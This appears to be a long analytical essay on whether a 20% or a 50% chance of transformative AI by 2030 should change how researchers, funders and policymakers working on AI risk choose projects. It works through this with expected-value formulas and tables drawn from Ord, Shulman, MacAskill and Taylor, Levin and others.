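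Greg Colbourn would act on a much lower probability than either 20% or 50%. In *AGI x-risk timelines* (2022), he argues that because so much is at stake, people should prepare for the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, not for the median date. He calls a 10% chance within ten years "crunch time" and adds that 6% or 7% would hardly change his actions. The chance within ten years is 43% on the 20% view and 82% on the 50% view, so his rule calls for urgent action on both. The deadline, when the chance reaches 10%, is late 2028 on the 20% view and August 2027 on the 50% view.

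Acting on a 10% probability makes sense if being unprepared is at least nine times as bad as preparing needlessly. That ratio is easy to accept when the alternative is doing nothing, but much harder when the choice is between two ways of preparing, because a project for late scenarios may also prevent a catastrophe. If everyone treated August 2027 as the deadline, they would abandon every project that needed longer, despite a 90% chance of having more time.

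Brundage later changed his mind about the value of forecasting. When he left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that most policymakers won't act on a problem unless they see it as urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is urgent. Fortune (2024) reported that he hoped to be more effective outside the company, because people often dismiss such warnings as hype when they come from industry. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* also lists forecasting AI progress among his research interests.

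His new argument is about persuasion, so it doesn't show that policymakers should act differently at 20% than at 50%. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord imagines a mayor who learns that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. She can't responsibly carry on as if it won't erupt. She should plan an evacuation at 20% just as she would at 50%, though at 50% she might also start moving people out.

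### Reasons to think a lot changes

Carl Shulman, who researches catastrophic risks, argued in reply to Brundage's post that some projects' results will be used only if AGI arrives within the next ten years. Doubling the probability of that doubles the chance that the results are useful, so it justifies spending twice as much on these projects, which can determine whether an expensive one happens at all.

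For a result that is useful only in an early scenario, going from 20% to 50% by 2030 justifies paying up to 2.5 times as much. The best amount to spend can rise by the same factor. Let x be the amount spent on a safeguard, p the probability of an early scenario and B a measure of how much the safeguard helps in one. With logarithmic returns, and with money worth its face value elsewhere, the funder wants to maximise:

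V = p × B × log(x) − x

The last dollar spent on the safeguard should do exactly as much good as it would elsewhere. That happens when p × B / x = 1, which gives:

x = p × B

If B is $1 billion, the funder should pay for the safeguard at either probability, but spend $200 million on it at 20% and $500 million at 50%.

Some projects that need a minimum amount of money can become worth funding. Shulman's examples include backing a preferred leading AI company and investing in chip production, either of which could absorb tens of billions of dollars a year. He added that the forecast affects spending outside AI. Funders compare protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases with what the same money could do to reduce AI risk, so if early AI becomes more likely, a biosecurity project may have to achieve more to win support.

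Brundage agreed that buying computing power or funding a preferred company could depend more on when AGI arrives than the policies he had in mind did, and said he would mention this as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post. But he thought timing mattered less than it seemed, because a leading company could shape norms and public attitudes even if AGI was a long way off. He thought that if these strategies were a mistake, it was probably because they sped up competition.

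The gap matters more clearly for a plan to buy most of the world's new high-end chips. In the discussion of Wentworth's argument, one participant expected chip makers to raise prices within months and expand production within about two years, and new suppliers to enter the market within about five, so the purchase would have little effect after that. The chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years is 24% on one view and 58% on the other. If the purchase were worth its enormous cost only when that chance was at least 40%, it would make sense on the second view but not on the first.

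One large funder published the changes in probability it thought would matter. The Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a competition in September 2022 for arguments that would change its mind about AI. It expected the answers to affect how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The table shows its starting probabilities and the thresholds for a $500,000 prize.

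| Question | Starting probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

The fund offered $1.5 million to anyone who could move either the first or the last probability below 3% or above 75%. It said that reaching these thresholds would significantly change its thinking. It focused less on small changes because large ones would have clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognise.

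Going from 20% to 45% multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so a fund that cared about that change would probably also care about going from 20% to 50%, which multiplies them by four. The fund offered equal prizes for moving its estimate of misalignment risk below 7% or above 35%. Carlsmith's reviewers, answering a closely related question, gave some estimates below 7% and others above 35%, so their disagreement about alignment could matter as much to a funder as a disagreement about dates.

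But the 20% was for a date more than 20 years away, not four. If the chance is the same each year, 20% by 2043 implied only about a 4% chance in any four-year period, and 45% implied about 11%. On the same assumption, someone who now gives a 20% chance by the end of 2030 would give 59% by January 2043, and someone who gives 50% would give 94%. By the fund's 2022 standards, both the 59% and the 94% are reasons to take AI much more seriously, but only the 94% is above the threshold for the larger prize.

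The thresholds don't show which grants the fund would have changed. It never had to decide, because FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, whose personal probabilities the fund had used, then wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked the same question about AGI by January 2043 and planned to give six winners a total of $225,000. At least two large funders thought better answers were worth paying for, even for a date two decades away.

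Brundage and Shulman can both be right, because Brundage is mostly asking which kinds of work are worth doing and Shulman is asking how much to spend on them. Moving from 20% to 50% is most likely to change which option someone should choose when they can choose only one and the options take different lengths of time to produce results.

### Projects that take years to pay off

Ord used to think there wasn't time for him to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and then wait for people to read it. If transformative AI arrives first, the book may come too late. But Ord puts the chance of that at only one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. If the chance were 50%, it would keep half.

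Those figures use the same five-year period for both probabilities. If the probabilities are instead for arrival by the end of 2030, a book finished five years from now keeps 76% of its value at a 20% probability and 42% at a 50% probability.

Whether he should write it depends on what else he could do. Suppose his best alternative would pay off in one year. Let P be the probability of arrival by the end of 2030 and n the number of extra years that the slower project needs. If each project is useless once transformative AI arrives, the slower one is the better choice only if its full value is more than m times that of the faster one:

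m = [1 / (1 − P)]^(n/4)

The book takes four years longer, so m is 1.25 at 20% and 2 at 50%. If the book would do three times as much good as the alternative, he should write it on either forecast. If it would do one and a half times as much, he should write it at 20% but not at 50%.

| Slower option | Extra wait | Times as good it must be at 20% | Times as good it must be at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
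| Pass a law a year later | 1 year | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Wait for better founders for a new organisation | 2 years | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| Write a book instead of doing a one-year project | 4 years | 1.25 | 2 |
| Choose a ten-year research plan over a five-year one | 5 years | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Develop a technology that takes 20 years longer | 20 years | 3.1 | 32 |

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. This is plausible because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. A writer with an unusually good idea, or an official about to get a powerful job, may make the same choice whether the probability is 20% or 50%. Someone with several similarly good options could easily choose differently.

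A funder who expects transformative AI early should be more willing to back a good but not ideal team than to wait for better founders. But impatience doesn't justify backing a team that could do serious harm. Even on the 50% view, half the probability is on scenarios where transformative AI arrives later, and she and everyone else would have to live with the consequences.

The longest projects are the most sensitive to the forecast. Reprogenetics, for example, would use reproductive technology to make future generations more intelligent, in the hope that they would be better able to solve alignment. One advocate says that several funders have turned it down because they expect AGI too soon. The advocate argues that if those funders think AGI has a 90% chance of arriving within 20 years, they should care a great deal whether the right figure is 40%. At 40%, a 20-year project would have a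 60% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, rather than 10%.

At the constant rates, the chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived after 20 years is 33% on the 20% view and 3% on the 50% view. The expected value of such a project is therefore more than ten times as high on the 20% view, a large enough difference to change many funders' decisions.

However, that comparison depends a lot on what happens after 2030. If the annual rate on the 50% view falls to 5.4% from 2031 on, perhaps because investment has dried up, the chance of having 20 years is 20% rather than 3%. A reprogenetics project is then only 1.6 times as valuable on the 20% view as on the 50% view. So before rejecting a slow project, a funder who expects early AI needs to decide what she would expect if it didn't come by 2030. She would also need to consider whether more intelligent people would build AI faster, as critics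 of the idea say they might.

People can also make the mistake of giving up on slow projects because they expect AGI soon. Ord nearly did this with *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he worried that AGI might be too close. He wrote it anyway, and has since met many people who work on these risks because they read it. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, has grown to more than 10,000 members over 17 years. Ord is recalling his own successes, so these examples don't show how often slow projects succeed, but they do show how much someone can lose by assuming there is no time.

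### Research agendas

One safety researcher who commented on Brundage's post said his work would depend on how much time was left. With about five years, he would scale up the most promising existing methods, despite their faults. With ten, he would try to develop new concepts that others could scale up later. With twenty, he would spend more time clarifying the problems, mentoring people and building the field. He guessed that a quarter to a half of AI safety researchers would find better forecasts similarly useful.

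He thought the ratio between deadlines mattered more than the number of years between them, so whether he had five years or ten was very relevant to his choice, and whether he had 20 or 25 was much less so. The median arrival date is four years away if the probability is 50% and about 12.4 years away if it is 20%. This roughly threefold difference is larger than the twofold difference he considered important. If he planned for the median, he would scale up existing methods at 50% and look for new concepts at 20%.

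Planning for the median alone would be a mistake. On the 20% view, a ten-year research plan has a 57% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, against 76% for a five-year plan. On the 50% view, the chances are 18% and 42%. To be the better choice, the ten-year plan would therefore have to be about 1.3 times as valuable as the five-year plan, if finished, on the 20% view, but 2.4 times as valuable on the 50% view. A researcher who thinks the new concepts from a ten-year plan would be twice as valuable as the results of a five-year plan should choose the ten-year plan on the 20% view and the five-year plan on the 50% view.

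She should also ask what kind of system she is preparing for, because research on today's models may be less useful for AI built later with new methods. Suppose research on current models keeps its full value in an early scenario and half of it in a late one. It would keep 60% of its value at 20%:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

At 50%, it would keep 75%. The change is modest, so such research is probably worth doing under either forecast unless late AI turns out to be very different. Wentworth advises investigating directly what the first dangerous systems will look like, rather than inferring it from a date. That seems right, but researchers can't yet answer that question, and a forecast of when the systems will arrive is one of their few clues.

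Wentworth didn't think a long project had to be a bet on transformative AI arriving late. He expected most lasting progress to come from problems that many approaches share. Solving one would help with both current and future methods, and the work might produce useful results along the way. Critics in the same discussion thought that some work, such as defining what it means for a system to be an agent, might produce results only after years of effort. A researcher who agrees with them has much more reason to care whether the probability is 20% or 50%.

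For the field as a whole, moving from 20% to 50% changes how many people should work on early scenarios. Suppose 1,000 researchers divide their work between early and late scenarios using the budget rule for logarithmic returns and equal leverage. They would assign 200 people to early scenarios at 20% and 500 at 50%, so 300 people would switch and the other 700 would continue as before. An individual researcher's choice may therefore depend entirely on the forecast, while someone advising the whole field would recommend most of the same projects at either probability.

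Training decisions work similarly. Wentworth compares a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of study with an experienced one who can contribute now but has less room to improve. If the young person needs four more years, she has to be worth more than 1.25 times as much to the field as the experienced one if the probability is 20%, and more than twice as much if it is 50%. An organisation hiring several people can take some of each and adjust the proportions.

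### Governance and laws

Most of the policies on Brundage's list are worth adopting whether the probability is 20% or 50%. An AI company that reports serious incidents, protects its models from theft and lets outsiders test them reduces risks that already exist. If such a measure takes a year to have an effect, the chance that it comes in time is 95% at the lower probability and 84% at the higher one. That difference would change a government's decision only if the decision were unusually close.

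A rule can be useful at both probabilities but deserve different amounts of effort. At 50%, regulators have more reason to assign their best staff to the leading AI companies immediately and to accept an imperfect test. At 20%, they can put more effort into training inspectors and developing better standards, though they still need some inspectors now.

The forecast also affects whom people should try to influence. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, one of today's leading developers will probably build it, since a new company would have little time to catch up. This favours working with those companies on security and testing. If it arrives later, new companies, Chinese developers or governments are more likely to lead, so relations with Chinese researchers and expertise inside governments become more valuable.

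Ord argues that the political situation could be very different by 2035. China might have built a strong chip industry in response to American export controls, or have invaded Taiwan, and a collapse in investment might have ruined today's leading companies. Unemployment caused by AI could make voters support much stricter rules. He therefore advises people who take late scenarios seriously not to tailor everything to current conditions or compromise their values to please those now in power.

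The chance that transformative AI arrives before the next US president takes office in January 2029 is 11% on the 20% view and 30% on the 50% view. On either view, it will probably arrive under a later president or not at all. A policy group that believes the 50% view should do more to prepare the current administration, but it would be reckless to depend on that administration alone.

The best time to pass a law can depend on whether the probability is 20% or 50%. Suppose legislators could have a rule for the most powerful AI systems in force by January 2028, about 13 months from now. The chance that it would come too late is about 6% on the 20% view and 17% on the 50% view. On either view it would probably arrive in time, so legislators should pass it if it is clearly worth having.

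Legislators might instead spend two more years consulting experts and have a better rule in force by January 2030. The chance of being too late would then be 16% under the 20% forecast and 41% under the 50% forecast. If the rule does no good once transformative AI has arrived, the later version has to be 12% better to justify the wait under the 20% forecast, and 41% better under the 50% forecast. Legislators who expect the extra work to make the rule 25% better should wait if the forecast is 20% and act now if it is 50%.

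Legislators may be able to avoid choosing between 2028 and 2030 by passing the simpler rule for 2028 and replacing it in 2030. David Collingridge, whom Brundage cites, observed that governments often regulate a technology before they know enough about it or after it has become hard to change. He recommended rules that governments can revise. But if the first law would make a better one harder to pass, for example by using up political support, legislators would have to choose, and the forecast would matter again.

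## Whether effort achieves more in early or late scenarios

Suppose someone can prepare for early scenarios or late ones, but not both. Let g be the good she would do in an early scenario divided by the good she would do in a late one, given what other people will do. By the break-even rule, she should prepare for early scenarios if g is above 4 when the probability of an early scenario is 20%, or above 1 when it is 50%. Raising the probability from 20% to 50% therefore changes her choice only if g is between 1 and 4.

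### The case for early scenarios

In his reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt argued that most people working on AI risk should focus on early scenarios, partly because few others are doing so. If transformative AI arrives late, governments, companies and new researchers will have had years to take up the problem, so today's workers will have done only a small share of the total work. Their share would be much larger if it arrived by 2030.

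He also thinks early scenarios are easier to plan for, because people can make a good guess at which companies will build the systems, what methods they will use and which politicians will be in power. People may also think more clearly about a concrete problem than about one decades away.

Cotton-Barratt tried to put numbers on these advantages in 2015, using estimates from his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the five decades after that. The median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, that work on it would be 1.5 times as relevant, and that the later problem would receive ten times the resources before anyone needed a solution. With logarithmic returns, extra work on the early problem was therefore about three times as valuable:

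0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Multiplying the last two numbers gives a g of 15. His colleagues' estimates varied widely, from 0.5 to 3 for relevance and from 1.4 to 30 for resources.

In a second model, he assumed that work done now attracts more people and money, so a 1% increase in the work done so far remains a 1% increase later. Under this assumption, extra work achieves more on whichever problem has received less attention. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, so g was only 3. Multiplying this by 0.22 gives 0.66, which favours the later problem. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

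Timing also favours early scenarios, because people can still prepare for late ones after 2030. Let x be the share of the field's effort that goes to early scenarios up to then. Let w be the amount of work people will do on late scenarios after 2030, as a multiple of all the field's work before it. With logarithmic returns and equally effective work, the best share is:

x = p × (1 + w), up to a maximum of 100%

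| Later work as a multiple of work before 2031 | Best early share at 20% | Best early share at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% |
| 4 or more | 100% | 100% |

The effective altruism community, whose members fund and do much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If the field grows at that pace and transformative AI arrives at the end of 2038, people will do 3.6 to 8.4 times as much work in the eight years after 2030 as in the four years before. In that case, the best share of effort to devote to early scenarios is at least 92%, whether the forecast is 20% or 50%.

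Greenblatt's last argument is that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI arrives early. Suppose an early project is half as useful as a late project in a late scenario, and a late project is a fifth as useful as an early project in an early one. The value of g needed to justify the early project then falls from 4 to 2.5 if the probability of early arrival is 20%, and from 1 to about 0.6 if it is 50%.

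### The case for late scenarios

The timing argument depends on the assumption that a project for late scenarios loses nothing by starting in 2031. That is reasonable for much technical research, but not for a project that needs ten years of uninterrupted work. New organisations and research fields take years to grow, and officials build up experience over decades. Oscar Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that many people in AI safety are still junior and will have much more influence later.

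Effort may also achieve more later because people will understand the problem better. Researchers have spent only a few years studying in depth some of the main dangers, such as the use of AI to stage a coup. People who wait can build on that research and may be able to use AI to do more themselves. If AI improves slowly after it reaches human level, funders could pay for large amounts of safety research done by AI, without recruiting and training people.

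Growth in resources is less certain. A footnote to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* cites estimates that the number of effective altruists grew 10% to 20% a year between 2015 and 2020. The money committed to their causes reached $46 billion in 2021, but $16.5 billion of that came from FTX, which collapsed the next year. Other people's resources will grow too, which makes each person's contribution less important.

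The prospect of growth doesn't mean that funders should save their money. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* compares the best spending schedule with a low, constant rate. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule does 39% better if the median date for AGI is 2030, 15% better if it is 2040 and 12% better if it is 2050. Strategies that do well across many scenarios also involve spending faster. But the paper's model deals poorly with research by outsiders, which matters most if AGI arrives late.

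Delaney adds a political reason to focus on late scenarios. Someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to adopt AI safety rules may do better to prepare proposals for a later government. But the safety community has unusually close ties to today's leading AI companies, and it would probably lose influence if a government project or a Chinese company took the lead.

### How the level of risk affects leverage

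Greenblatt thinks most kinds of work achieve more in riskier scenarios. Scenarios where AI arrives early are more dangerous, which is a reason to focus on them. In a similar argument that Delaney calls "firefighting", if AI is probably safe, most of the remaining danger may come from unusually early arrival, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should focus on that case.

He also gives the opposite argument. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain if AI arrives early might do more good by focusing on late scenarios, where people have a better chance of avoiding it. He calls this "playing to your outs", after card players who plan for the few cards that could still let them win.

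Both arguments can follow from an S-shaped curve on which extra effort achieves little when success is very unlikely or almost assured. If s is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the curve is logistic, a small amount of extra effort raises s in proportion to:

s × (1 − s)

This is highest when s is 50%. The table shows g for four sets of invented probabilities, assuming the same effort moves people equally far along the curve in both scenarios.

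| View of the risk | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if early | Chance if late | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 99% | 4.8 |
| Moderate | 70% | 79% | 1.3 |
| High | 10% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Extreme | 1% | 10% | 0.11 |

Whether the chance of an early scenario is 20% or 50%, a person who thinks the risk is low should focus on early scenarios, and a person who thinks it is high should focus on late ones. The forecast changes this choice only for someone who thinks the risk is moderate.

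Nobody knows whether the real curve has this shape. Pessimists could also try to make late scenarios more likely. If AI would otherwise arrive too soon for research alone to make it safe, a campaign to delay it could be the most useful work. The delay would help more if researchers had already begun projects that could use the extra time.

### MacAskill and Taylor's estimates

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare in more detail how much people could achieve if AI companies fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

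| Date | Likely leader | State of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading US companies | Little use of AI outside software, no binding treaties on transformative AI and no major US government spending on AI safety research |
| 2035 | Probably the US, perhaps with a new company or government project, but possibly China | Governments and firms have had years to get used to AI at or above today's level |
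| 2045 | The US and China equally likely | AI is a normal part of the economy, and progress after automation is probably slower |

MacAskill and Taylor point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is better. Let s be the chance of avoiding a takeover and v the value of the future if people avoid one. Work against takeover raises s by Δs, and work to improve the world afterwards raises v by Δv:

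Gain from preventing takeover = Δs × v

Gain from improving the future = s × Δv

The usual case for early scenarios is about Δs alone. To estimate v as well, MacAskill and Taylor assume that most of the future's value lies in getting close to the best possible outcome. They then multiply the four probabilities below, each estimated assuming that the conditions above it hold. "Extreme concentration of power" means fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources.

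| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect and bargain well | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
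| Value of the future | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

On Taylor's published estimates, the future is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027, and on MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. Without rounding, the differences are 31% and 56%. Their table mistakenly gives Taylor's value for 2045 as 0.14, but her four factors multiply to about 0.16. Her 2035 future is therefore worth 75% more than her 2045 one, not 93% as published.

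MacAskill and Taylor name extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future looks worse if AI research is automated by 2027. But that condition makes a difference of only 5% on Taylor's numbers and 8% on MacAskill's. Most of the gap comes from the last two conditions, where Taylor calls her numbers "illegible guesses" and MacAskill is especially unsure of the final one. Some of that gap may still reflect concentration of power, since a group of 100 rulers would meet the first condition but be less likely to include people with good values.

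They expect the future to be worse after 2035 mainly because China is more likely to lead. Both put the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% if China gains a decisive advantage, well above their figures for the United States. Anyone who disagrees would expect a smaller drop between 2035 and 2045.

Their three dates can be applied roughly to the 20% and 50% forecasts by giving early scenarios the 2027 value, arrivals between 2031 and 2040 the 2035 value, and later arrivals the 2045 value. If annual rates are constant, more than half of the late scenarios fall after 2040 on the 20% view, but fewer than a fifth do on the 50% view. The average late scenario is therefore worth less on the 20% view.

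| Estimates used | Early value divided by late value at 20% | Early value divided by late value at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| MacAskill | 0.82 | 0.69 |

This comparison assumes that transformative AI arrives when AI research is automated, though it may arrive later. It also uses the 2027 value of the future for arrival in 2030, although the true value is probably closer to the 2035 one. Even so, the value of the future makes much less difference than the fourfold gap in odds. On Taylor's numbers, if the probability is 20%, someone should work on early scenarios if she could reduce takeover risk more than 3.9 times as much there as in late ones. At 50%, the threshold is 1.2 times. On MacAskill's numbers, the thresholds are 4.9 and 1.5 times.

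### Advice for workers, funders and people improving the future

MacAskill and Taylor think work to prevent takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is automated within two to ten years. They advise experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to focus on scenarios at the early end of that range. These people are scarce, and they may well be able to reduce the risk by over 50% more if automation happens in 2027 than if it happens in 2035, enough to outweigh the difference in the value of the future between the two scenarios.

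Funders with tens of billions of dollars should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because nobody could usefully spend that much on safety in a year or two. A funder with a few million dollars and a good team ready to start doesn't face that limit, so she may have as much reason as the researchers to act on early scenarios.

People trying to make the future better if humanity avoids AI takeover should tentatively focus on scenarios around 2045. Their work matters only if humanity does avoid takeover, which MacAskill and Taylor think is more likely in later scenarios. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% in an early scenario and 79% in a late one, the same improvement is worth 13% more in the late one. If the chances are 10% and 30%, it is worth three times as much. But MacAskill and Taylor don't know whether people could achieve a larger improvement in a late scenario, when they would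 understand more but have less influence over whoever builds the AI.

Whether work is more valuable in early or late scenarios also depends on the project. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives early. Outreach to students, support for candidates for junior political offices and building an AI safety community in China make more sense if it arrives late. Delaney thinks US government policy matters on almost any timeline.

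MacAskill and Taylor present this as a rough research note. They first expected the future to be better if AI arrived later, but changed their minds when they considered China's growing influence. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made 2027 look best. The general formula is therefore more useful than the numbers they put into it. A difference of 30% to 60% in the value of the future is small compared with the uncertainty about how much risk anyone can reduce.

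### Levin's master's degree

In Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin shows how leverage can change a career decision. He imagines someone who could start a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference after that.

If she plans for transformative AI at the end of 2033, the two options are equally good, because seven years of work without the degree achieve as much as five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness with it. But Levin thinks she should plan for when the most important decisions about AI will happen, which may be years before or after it arrives. In a conversation with him, Greenblatt suggested rough weights for the decisions in each period. Levin then multiplied each weight by his estimate of how much good her work would do in that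 period.

| Period | Importance of decisions | Leverage multiplier | Weight after leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the multipliers, the degree is slightly better:

Job now: 15 + 25 + 20 = 60

Degree first: 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63

The period after 2036 adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't affect the choice. With the multipliers, the degree is much worse:

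Job now: 3 × 15 + 25 + 20 = 90

Degree first: 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63

Levin adapted the multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey. He says they may be totally wrong, though he finds the arguments for larger differences about as good as those for smaller ones. His conclusion in favour of the job holds for any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to be worth the wait.

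The same calculation works for the 20% and 50% forecasts if each period is weighted by the chance that transformative AI arrives in it. At constant annual rates, she should skip the degree if the multiplier for work before 2029 is above about 1.2 on the 20% forecast or 0.7 on the 50% forecast. If her work would do equal good in every period, she should take the degree on the 20% forecast and the job on the 50% forecast. If it would do 25% more good before 2029, she should take the job on both.

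Her choice would be harder if she could do little in an entry-level job. Levin assumes her effectiveness doesn't grow with experience, but someone who would spend two years on the job learning the basics gives up less by studying. He also says the degree is fairly flexible because it remains useful if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Research aimed at late scenarios is riskier because researchers have to guess what AI development will look like by then.

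### Whether the field already leans early

Ord agrees that early scenarios deserve more effort than their probability alone would justify, because they would catch people least prepared. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to hedge against them. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk hedge strongly, and may even be betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone in the field is working on.

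Levin thinks the field's effort may already be close to his leverage-weighted shares, which put 44% on the years before 2029. One reader of Ord's essay disagreed that the field was well hedged, arguing that much research on problems other than alignment would come too late to help if AI arrived soon. Delaney suggests a survey of how much effort goes to each period, which would help settle this.

The reason g is high matters because g falls as more people work on early scenarios. If g is 3 only because early scenarios receive a third as much work as late ones, then with logarithmic returns it would fall to 1 once the two received equal work. The best early shares of the field's budget would then be 20% and 50% on the two forecasts, the same as the forecast probabilities. If g is 3 because early work is easier to target, the best shares are 43% and 75%. The budget rule already accounts for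 neglect, so a funder who also includes it in g counts it twice.

In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord rejects the advice that everyone should choose quick projects. He argues that a slow project can be the best choice even if the risk of AGI arriving early halves its expected value, provided it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one. He also warns against choosing a plan just to avoid feeling foolish later, since a person whose project AI makes obsolete may still have made the right decision.

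He thinks the field can cover every plausible date if some people specialise in early scenarios and others in late ones, so individuals don't need to hedge. Delaney agrees, and would have staff at leading AI companies focus on very early arrival and high-school students on late arrival, even if they all believe the same forecast.

Delaney tentatively suggests that people in general aim for the 30th percentile of their timeline, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance of arrival. That is spring 2033 on the 20% view and early 2029 on the 50% view. These dates are a little over four years apart, compared with about eight and a half years between the two views' medians.

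### Leverage estimates on which 20% and 50% agree

The next table applies the published estimates to the choice between early and late scenarios. Levin's multipliers give a different g on each forecast because the 20% forecast puts more of the late scenarios after 2036, when Levin thinks effort achieves least. The Taylor and MacAskill rows assume that a person could reduce takeover risk equally in early and late scenarios.

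| Estimate | g at 20% | g at 50% | Choice at 20% | Choice at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt, direct work | 15 | 15 | Early | Early |
| Levin | 3.9 | 2.8 | Almost equal | Early |
| Cotton-Barratt, work that attracts more work | 3 | 3 | Late | Early |
| Taylor | 1.01 | 0.83 | Late | Late |
| MacAskill | 0.82 | 0.69 | Late | Late |

Cotton-Barratt's figures are the least reliable for 2030, because his early period ran until 2035 and the field has grown since he collected them. A g of 15 would now be hard to defend for most work. Levin's are more recent, but he doesn't trust them much either.

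The choice is clearest for people at either end of a career. A student who could achieve little before 2030 probably has a g well below 1, so she should prepare for late scenarios even if early arrival has a 50% chance. An experienced alignment researcher might have a g of 3. Suppose half the value of her work on early scenarios would carry over to late ones, and a fifth of the value of her work on late scenarios would carry over to early ones. Working on early scenarios is then the better choice if her g is above 2.5 at a 20% chance of early arrival, or above 0.6 at 50%, so she should work on them under either forecast.

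The forecast matters more to a funder who is choosing between paying for safety tests now and starting a research institute that would take six years to become useful. If she thinks the tests would do twice as much good in an early scenario as the institute would in a late one, and that the tests wouldn't help in a late scenario or the institute in an early one, she should fund the institute if the probability of an early scenario is 20% and the tests if it is 50%.
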